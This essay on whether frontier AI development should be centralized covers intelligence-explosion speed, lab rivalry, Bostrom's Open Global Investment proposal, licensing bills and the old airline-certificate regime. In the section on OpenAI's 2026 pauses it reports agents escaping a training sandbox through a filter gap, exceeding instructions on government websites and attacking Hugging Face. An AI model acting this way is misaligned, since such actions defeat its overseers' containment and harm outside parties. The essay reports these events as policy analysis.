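Estimates of the speed-up differ widely. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought and Tom Houlden guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A three-month lead would equal at least nine months of progress at the old speed in the first case, and at least 30 months in the second.

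Much depends on whether extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data from four leading labs. One version of their model implied that researchers could replace computing power, but a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that a lab needs both. *AI 2027* assumes that a large shortage of computing power limits progress, but still forecasts that 300,000 automated researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, would make the methods of its fictional company, OpenBrain, improve about 50 times as fast.

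Opinion at Forethought about an intelligence explosion became somewhat more cautious in 2026. MacAskill now leans towards a fairly mild one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, published in January, still calls an intelligence explosion fairly likely and adds that nobody can yet rule out one that is very fast, long-lasting and concentrated in a single project.

### How far apart developers are

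Public rankings in late 2026 showed no company far ahead. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the model nine points above Google's previous one. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which Artificial Analysis ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When new models come out this often, a company can lose first place in weeks.

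Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how far the rest of the world is behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores to compare them with the best publicly available closed models. It calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A country could therefore be close behind in general ability and much further behind in a skill with military uses.

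If efficiency triples each year at a steady rate, a company with a three-month lead has methods about 1.3 times as efficient as its rivals', which is far too small an advantage to dominate them. But these figures compare only models that people outside the companies can use. If a leading lab used each model internally for three months before releasing it, and the open-weight developer released its own immediately, a measured gap of three months would really be six. Rankings also don't show how much of a lab's research its AI already does, or how many chips it has for experiments. The public might therefore not see the first sign of a company pulling away.

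### What OpenAI's pause cost

A company that is far ahead can stop to investigate a problem without losing first place, though OpenAI stopped in September 2026 without such a lead.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that filters internet address look-ups and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and retested its defences, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

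OpenAI began the wider pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the original incident (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*), so the full halt lasted about a week at most.

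The best evidence of the burden such pauses impose comes from an earlier one. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then tightened its security and stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the slowdown would delay later releases.

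Liu adds that OpenAI was already under commercial pressure. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. It still paused again in September, and in mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked its newest model in the top two. That model may have been nearly finished before the pause, so the ranking is weak evidence that pausing did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position.

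In theory, an 11-day pause should barely reduce a company's lead. If efficiency triples each year, a rival's methods improve by about 3% in that time, and even in Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion they become only 1.4 times as efficient. During a four-month pause in the same explosion, they would become about 46 times as efficient. OpenAI could close a gap in a network filter within days, but a model that showed signs of deception might take months to investigate. The September pause therefore showed that a company in a close race will stop briefly for a problem it knows how to fix.

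Other companies did not slow down with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI described its August changes, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" and meant to keep its lead, whereas supporters of centralization hope that a leader would use its lead to slow down.

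OpenAI decided when its systems were safe enough to restart. Liu reports that some readers of its August announcement asked how anyone else could check, while others suspected that the "safety pause" might be an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. In November OpenAI let four outside groups begin assessments inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had promised outside researchers access like an employee's, but the pilot seems much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

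The tools for stopping have improved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. A company far ahead of its rivals would have the tools and the time to pause, but its managers would still decide whether to do so unless someone outside could refuse permission to continue.

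### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would have deliberately widened the project's lead. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

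If the second-placed company did this, the leader would lose its closest rival and gain staff and computers. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a merger of the top two teams makes the winner safer. The merger would also give the combined project more power and leave it with one fewer informed critic.

OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival met the conditions. It could honestly decide that the rival's values were wrong, its safety work too weak or its AGI more than two years away. It might not know how good the rival's secret models were. The charter is a statement of principles rather than a contract, so a rival would probably have no way to enforce it.

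Bostrom lists promises to support a competing project as one of the things that complicate a public listing. Stock-market investors would have reason to dislike such a promise, since it could require the company to give up its main business just as that business became most valuable. Axios reported in August 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list.

### When a project becomes a government

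*AGI and World Government* explains how a company with a large enough lead could end up ruling. Someone has to choose the principles its AGI will follow, most obviously the project's governing board. If the board also settles unclear cases and can change the principles, it controls the behavior of the AGI and its successors. A large intelligence explosion could then turn this control over a product into a decisive strategic advantage. The project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing comparable AI.

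The company could choose to give power back, perhaps by publishing the weights or handing them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. Forethought is tentative about its conclusions from this scenario, which requires alignment to work and the intelligence explosion to be large.

Of the three kinds of project it considers, Forethought thinks a company is the least likely to reach this position. A company starts with far less military power than its home government, which can monitor it and take control, or threaten to, if it becomes too powerful. A government's own project would face no stronger power at home, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A consortium might include the countries best able to make those threats, so fewer outsiders could restrain it.

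This argument depends on the government noticing in time. A company that used its best models only internally might look like an ordinary competitor until its advantage was large. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would not stop such a company, because that order did not restrict training, which is where the advantage would grow. Forethought also expects that a government that did step in would set up a project hastily and without other countries. Such a project would move control from a few executives to a few officials.

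If a company did succeed, its form of government would be bad. Nobody has developed or tested corporate governance for holding political power. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive would make that person nearly an autocrat. An AGI that obeyed the company's formal structure would be little better if the chief executive outwitted the board, made a deal with it or ignored it. Even if the company followed its rules, its largest shareholders would rule everyone else. For these reasons Forethought would rather have governments lead the first AGI project, even though a company is less likely to become a world government.

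### The board as a check

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the best-known test of a board's power over an AI company's chief executive. A nonprofit board controlled the company, although investors, chiefly Microsoft, had put in billions of dollars. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to the investors.

On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They gave the public no details. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and only one of those four directors kept a seat.

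The board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman. It lost because his supporters could take the company's main assets, its people and their knowledge, to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, attributed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who learned of a product only when the public did would have had trouble judging what the company was doing internally.

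OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, but its nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors. A future dispute between the board and the chief executive could go differently if AI did most of the research, because employees' threats to leave would matter less. That might help a board that wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive, or a chief executive who wanted to ignore the board. The outcome would depend largely on whose instructions the AI systems accepted, so a board could secure its position before any dispute by controlling who could instruct them.

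### Open Global Investment

Bostrom responds to this concentration of power by proposing to spread the ownership of AGI companies instead of replacing the companies. He presents Open Global Investment (OGI) as a model for the period before superintelligence and says the present system already roughly resembles it. OGI has five elements.

- **Wide international ownership.** People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares, including those of rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
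- **Protection against seizure.** Governments would promise not to nationalize the company or impose special punitive taxes, and it would place some data centres abroad.
- **Stronger corporate governance.** The board would meet more often than usual and have its own means of internal oversight, and nonprofits would ideally hold a significant part of the shares.
- **A government framework for safety.** The host government could block products, stop development until the company met its standards, and vet technical staff. It might also form a partnership with the company.
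- **International agreements.** Countries could add common safety rules or assurances to one another, as far as these were desirable and feasible.

In the one-company version, governments would help a single "AGI Corp" with subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy them. In the many-company version, governments would do none of this, and the market would look much as it does now. Bostrom does not choose between them. He expects competition to be better for consumers if AGI is an ordinary technology, but if misaligned superintelligence is a serious danger, a leader needs room to pause, which favours one company.

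A few shareholders can control a widely owned company if their shares carry extra votes. Bostrom describes a company with three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If only 0.1% of all shares had 1,000 votes and the rest had one, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have just over half the votes. He would like both votes and profits to be spread widely, but he also suggests giving founders some of the shares with extra votes. Yicai reported in August 2026 that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes before it listed, to protect their control.

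#### The dual veto

Bostrom argues that OGI offers two ways to stop a dangerous project, because the company can decide not to build or release a system and the government can forbid it. A government project has only one. But the company's veto is weak in the version with many companies since, as Bostrom notes, a rival may build what a cautious company refuses to. The dual veto therefore works best with one company, although that version also has the fewest outside critics.

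Two vetoes also provide no protection when the company and the government want the same thing. Bostrom expects that fast progress would require them to work closely together, perhaps with officials inside the company or on an oversight board. That would help the government act in time but make each side less independent of the other.

Protecting the company from seizure would also weaken the government's control over it. Forethought considers a company unlikely to become a world government because its own government could take it over, but Bostrom wants to make a takeover as difficult and expensive as possible. He would keep the government's power to regulate, so officials could still order the company to stop, but they would have fewer ways to force it if it disobeyed.

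One of his safeguards would give foreign governments a share in the veto. Data centres would keep running only while enough countries sent regular signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines, so no single country could blackmail the project.

#### Compared with the other models

Bostrom thinks OGI would spread benefits more widely than an American Manhattan Project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and no one else would score about 0.96, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the lower figure applies to OGI only if ownership of an AGI company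 would match ownership of shares in general. Founders and early investors now hold much larger stakes than such a match would give them.

He also expects OGI to need little public money, to suit existing companies and investors, and to keep AGI in civilian society, where courts and the public can see more than they could if security agencies ran the project.

A CERN for AGI might be fairer and more acceptable to other great powers. But Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies because its staff would come from many countries, and he doubts it could keep up with a company. Intelsat is closer to OGI because its members invested and earned a return, but only OGI lets individuals and private companies buy shares, which would give investors from many countries a personal reason to defend the project against seizure. Other governments might prefer an Intelsat, which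 would seem more legitimate and would keep their profits out of reach of American taxes. Any of these projects would need further measures to prevent rival projects.

Bostrom also thinks property rights would bind the United States more firmly than a treaty. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and the treaty's other parties then have no remedy in American courts. Foreign shareholders could sue for compensation under the Constitution's takings clause.

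#### Objections and replies

One commenter, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic for fear of adding to AI risk, objected that OGI would hand an enormous windfall to founders and investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate money people earned under the existing rules, but that higher taxes on extreme gains, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, would fit the model.

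Another objection was that the model lets companies do as they like and provides no defense if a company or its AI tries to take over the world. Bostrom answered that governments would regulate the companies and could watch them closely for signs of a power grab, and that a misaligned AI is a danger under every model. He replied similarly to the complaint that profit corrupts companies, saying that officials and the heads of nonprofits also abuse their positions. These replies are fair as comparisons, but they rely on regulations that the paper does not describe to prevent a takeover.

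A third commenter pointed out that China has weaker property rights and a ruling party that interferes more in companies. Bostrom said that this makes a Chinese version of OGI less likely, not less desirable. This is a significant concession, because his main argument for OGI is that it is more practical than the alternatives. He told someone who wanted to stop AGI altogether that OGI would be the wrong model for that goal, and that he thought AI was more likely to be aligned than shut down.

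The American side of the bargain also looks weaker than it did when Bostrom wrote in 2025. The government's measures against Anthropic in 2026 took none of its property, so constitutional protection against seizure would not have compensated its shareholders. Foreign investors in an AGI company would face the risk of similar pressure, and a promise never to nationalize the company would not protect them.

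## Licences that limit the number of developers

A government can also leave frontier AI in private hands and use licences to decide which companies may build or release it. How much this centralizes development depends on who can get a licence.

A licence for frontier AI could be open to anyone who meets a standard, open in principle but expensive to get, or issued only in a fixed number. Only a fixed number would guarantee that there were few developers. Anyone who passes the test can get a driving licence, so the number of drivers has no limit. Approval for a new medicine is also open to everyone in principle, but clinical trials cost so much that small firms often sell their drugs to large ones before the last stage. New York City fixed the number of its taxi licences in 1937, and for decades newcomers had to buy or rent one from an existing holder.

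The cost of a licence alone would probably exclude few companies. If tests, audits and resident inspectors cost each developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.2% of its revenue, which is about $46 billion a year at its second-quarter 2026 rate. A start-up earning $50 million could not pay that, but it could not afford a frontier training run anyway.

A security requirement could exclude far more developers. If a law in 2024 had made RAND's highest security level a condition of training, no developer would have qualified at first, and the first licences would probably have gone to companies that the government helped to secure their data centres.

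### From a Senate hearing to approval in practice

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. He said the rules should not slow down small start-ups, but critics suspected OpenAI of wanting protection from competitors.

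Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), arguing that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator that could enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the wide release of frontier models and perhaps their training. They did not propose a fixed number of licences, and they thought licensing suitable only for the riskiest activities because it could slow innovation and favour established firms. Several of them worked for such firms, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

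Support for licensing then weakened. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would force the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the department would only make recommendations on licensing. Altman told another Senate committee that year that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found, in a comparison that runs to June 2026, that the most demanding state bills failed and milder ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

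Government approval began without a statute, through the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

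This is formally voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that public release does not require official approval. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department's export letter took Fable 5 offline.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such clearances amount to licensing in practice. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

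Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI could have legally released GPT-5.6, but the Fable letter had given it good reason to wait. Since then the largest American developers have in practice needed the government's agreement before a wide release, under a system with no published test and no right of appeal. Industry and government had no agreed standard for how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be to raise an alarm, and one person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that such a standard might have prevented it. In August five Democratic senators pressed the administration over what the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand called "chaotic, opaque oversight" (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

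### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Representative Lori Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House.

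| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | No developer needs a licence | Developers of advanced models | No separate licence, but models must meet government standards |
| For what | Nothing in advance | Release | Tests come before release and before use inside the company |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
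| Who can block a model | The government, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The same | The Commerce Secretary |
| Limits on speed | None | None | The regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in the resources that go into a model |
| Limit on the number of developers | None | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers who inspect developers, but not the developers themselves. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, licensed verifiers in the original July version would judge whether each very large developer had an adequate safety plan, and a separate auditor would certify that the company followed it. The Commerce Department would intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists fines of up to $10 million a day. Anthropic took in about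 $126 million a day in the second quarter, so the largest fine would have been about 8% of its revenue. A company that expected a new model to earn more than the fine might choose to pay it.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman described in 2023, and it would turn the administration's informal approvals into law. But its licence applies at release, so a developer could use an unlicensed model internally to automate its own research.

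The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They see the timetable as the draft's biggest problem, because the power to issue emergency halts would start almost at once but most other measures would take 18 months. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be about five times as efficient after 18 months. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The other two bills also leave stronger state laws in place. A Senate draft in September, however, would have overridden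 state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

All three proposals would let any developer that met the requirements continue, so none is designed to centralize development, but delays could still have that effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyses a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, counts roughly five frontier labs and warns that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency can keep up. If five labs each released models at Google's recent pace of four in seven weeks and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have about 12 reviews under way at any time. According to Axios, CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress thinks it needs $84 million a year for its existing tasks.

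### Why the companies cannot simply agree

The leading developers could in theory limit themselves without a law, but antitrust law is an obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In its report on the case, the Associated Press said that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

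The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and rivals who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily made one. An actual pact to delay models would be much easier to challenge in court, and good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

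In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and a bipartisan group proposed a bill that would let companies coordinate solely to reduce AI security risks by delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models. Companies would have to give written notice first, according to a summary by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The bill's wording covers deployment, so an agreement to slow down training might still be legally risky.

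However, competitors can legally lobby Congress together for a rule that they could not legally agree on among themselves. A licensing law could therefore impose a slowdown that benefits everyone. It could also protect the existing companies from newcomers, as happened in American aviation.

### Forty years without a new major airline

In 1938, with the airlines' support, Congress put commercial flying under the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Airlines needed a certificate from the Board to fly between states, and it also controlled their routes, fares and mergers. Sixteen large carriers received certificates for routes they already flew. A newcomer had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service.

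The Board applied that test so strictly that it became a cap on the number of airlines, though the test itself set no limit. The Board licensed small airlines for local routes after the Second World War. But between 1950 and 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to join the major carriers, according to *Civil Aeronautics Board Practices and Procedures* (1975), the report of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy. In 1967 World Airways applied to fly from coast to coast at low fares. The Board did not act for six years and then dismissed the application as out of date. By 1978 mergers had reduced the original sixteen carriers to about ten.

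The cap raised prices. The Board had no authority over airlines that stayed within one state. In 1975 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on one of these airlines cost about $19, while a flight of the same length from Chicago to Minneapolis cost about $39. California did have good weather and heavy traffic, as the established airlines pointed out, but Southwest was also undercutting them inside Texas. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that deregulation left fares about a fifth lower than they would otherwise have been.

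High fares did not make the airlines very profitable, because they competed on whatever the Civil Aeronautics Board did not regulate. They added flights, better meals and piano lounges, and by the early 1970s their planes were flying about half empty. Limiting the number of airlines had not stopped this competition, so in 1971 the Board let American, TWA and United collude to cut flights on several long routes.

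Flying became much safer during these forty years, but the cap was probably not the main reason. From 1958 a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, wrote the safety rules and certified any airline that met them. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling after Congress removed the cap in 1978. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents, which gives some support to the idea that competitive pressure erodes safety. But safety inspections seem to have been enough to outweigh that effect, even without a limit on entry.

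The Board was supposed to be independent. It had five members with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. But Congress had also told it to promote the industry, and it dealt every day with the same few airlines, while people who might have flown with a new airline did not know what it would have offered them. In the early 1970s the Board stopped considering most new routes without announcing it. The economist George Stigler cited its refusal to admit new major airlines in 1971, when he argued that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit.

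The cap ended because reformers gained control of the Board. Kennedy's hearings publicized the cheap fares in California and Texas, President Ford backed reform, and in 1977 President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, as chairman. Kahn loosened the rules on fares and entry as far as the existing law allowed. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. Most large airlines opposed it, but United supported it. The Board closed at the end of 1984.

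The same case would be harder to make against a cap on AI developers. Unlicensed firms could show that they sold AI more cheaply, but not that one more frontier project would be safe, and a mistake could be irreversible. A regulator that wanted to protect the existing companies would therefore always have a respectable reason to refuse another one.

### One project for training, many companies for everything else

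Another option is to cap the number of developers only at the most dangerous stage. In the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's paper on a single Western project, someone suggested that one centralized project do the pre-training and assess its models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project could do some later training to evaluate risks and to make AI agents for its own research, but strict rules would ban it from every other activity and outsiders would monitor it closely.

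This would end the race within the West to train ever-larger models. The project also could not charge customers monopoly prices, shape how people used the models for its own benefit, or spend huge profits on lobbying, because its only customers would be the companies. Many countries split up their electricity industries in a similar way, with one regulated company running the grid and competing firms selling power.

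The boundary between the stages is less clear in AI than in electricity. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward that follows pre-training. Companies could race on reinforcement learning instead of pre-training if they were allowed to do unlimited amounts of it, but they would have little to do beyond packaging the models as products if the project did it all.

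Companies that held copies of the weights could adapt the models freely, but each copy would be another target for thieves. If the project kept the weights on its own computers and let companies adapt the models remotely, it would learn a great deal about its customers and could cut any of them off.

The larger weakness is that the project would keep the agents that do AI research. During an intelligence explosion, the project could become far more capable without selling anything, and the ban on other activities would depend on monitors who might understand its newest systems less well than it did. The suggestion's author conceded that more work was needed on whether anyone could robustly limit the project's power. The design would do more to prevent commercial abuse than a seizure of power. It would also reduce the number of outside experts, since the companies would no longer train frontier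 models from scratch.

### Racing among a few licensees

A cap at the current number of frontier developers would do little to slow them down. In Gan's model, cutting the number of labs from five to three hardly lowers the risk of catastrophe, while a shared limit on pace that can last for years lowers it far more than cutting the number to two. The conditions attached to a licence therefore matter more than the number of licences, and of the three proposals in Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would allow a limit on pace. The outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also includes speed limits, to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

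A small number of licensees would still make such a limit easier to enforce. A regulator could keep permanent staff in three companies more easily than in thirty, and each licensee could more easily see whether the others were obeying. Licensees would also have a reason to obey, since a company that broke the rules could lose a very valuable licence.

The wording of a limit affects who gains from it. Suppose that one company's capability is 100 on some scale and another's is 80, and that the law lets each grow by up to 50% a year. After two years they could reach 225 and 180, so the law would protect the leader's advantage. If the law instead set the same ceiling for everyone, rising from 100 to 225 over the same period, the second company could catch up. Neither would gain by cutting corners to exceed the ceiling, but they would reach it together, so neither would have a lead that it could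 use to pause if the regulator's control broke down.

Requiring a licence to release a model does not limit the number of developers. At the pace of Forethought's intelligence explosion scenario, a developer's internal methods would become about 2.6 times as efficient during a 30-day review of the model it wanted to sell. The review would protect the public from a dangerous product, but the gap between what the company sold and what it used internally would keep growing.

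Limits on capability are also harder to police than airline fares. The Board knew every ticket price, but researchers disagree about how to measure general capability, and companies would have reason to develop skills that the official tests missed. A limit on computing power would be simpler, but it would gradually become less effective as AI methods improved.

### Who gains power

A licensing agency can forbid a model but cannot order a company to build one, so it has less control than the head of a government project. Licensing also leaves several companies able to criticize the agency and each other. But a company that needs approval for each new model, every few months, has more to fear from officials than one that needs a certificate only once.

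Control of the agency therefore matters. All three proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the letter about Fable 5. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers. A president who wanted a model to favour his party, or wanted to punish a company for refusing a military contract, could work through an official he could dismiss. An independent board would make this harder, but the Civil Aeronautics Board was independent and ended up serving the airlines.

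AI companies are already trying to shape their regulator. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. A month later Amodei called for embedded evaluators and slower frontier AI development. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or may see no conflict between the bill and these proposals, but legislators cannot easily tell sincere advice on safety from advice that happens to suit the company.

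A fixed number of licences would give the holders more reason to try to control the agency. Each licence would gain value with every applicant the agency refused, as taxi licences did in New York, so all the holders would want the agency to keep refusing applicants. They would have much less to gain from controlling an agency that had to license everyone who passed a published test.

Much of an agency's power would depend on whether a missed deadline counts as approval or refusal. Under the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, which gives companies a reason to want a slow and underfunded regulator. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, officials could block a model by ignoring the application, as the Board did with World Airways. Refusal is the safer default for a technology that nobody can recall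 after release, but the law would then have to let a court order the agency to decide within days.

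## How excluded great powers might respond

A country's licensing rules bind only companies under its own law, so it still has to deal with foreign developers. A US government project, a dominant American company or a consortium of allies would have the same problem. Each would rely for safety mainly on a lead that gave it time to check its AI, and a major state outside the project could shorten or end that lead. The Soviet Union, for example, rejected the Baruch Plan and kept building its own bomb.

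### What an excluded power could do

| Response | Effect on the project's lead | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up its own developers | Shrinks | Both sides have less time to check their models |
| Merge its developers into one project | Shrinks if the merger works | Its companies stop racing each other, but two national projects race instead |
| Steal the model weights | Disappears until the next model | The project can no longer afford to pause, and the thief may drop the safeguards |
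| Cut off chips or minerals | Depends on who needs the supplies more | Slower development gives safety research more time |
| Sabotage the project | Shrinks | The project slows down, but its staff spend the time on repairs |
| Threaten war | Unchanged unless the project gives way | The threat could force a pause, or start a war |
| Bargain for a share | Matters less | The outsider has less reason to race if it believes the promise |
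| Join the project | No longer needed against that country | The race between members ends, but more governments can leak secrets or delay decisions |

A rival that speeds up erodes a project's lead fastest when the project pauses. Suppose a project is 12 months ahead and the rival starts working twice as fast as the project. The rival would catch up in 12 months if the project kept going, but in only six if it stopped to investigate a problem.

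Stealing a model is quicker than developing one, but the thief still needs chips to run it. A country with a tenth of the project's computing power could run about a tenth as many AI researchers, so its research would progress more slowly even with identical weights.

Supply restrictions work best when imposed years in advance. China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. A similar measure could delay new data centres, but it would do little to slow a project that already had its chips and was close to AGI.

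### The argument that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) without trying to stop it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

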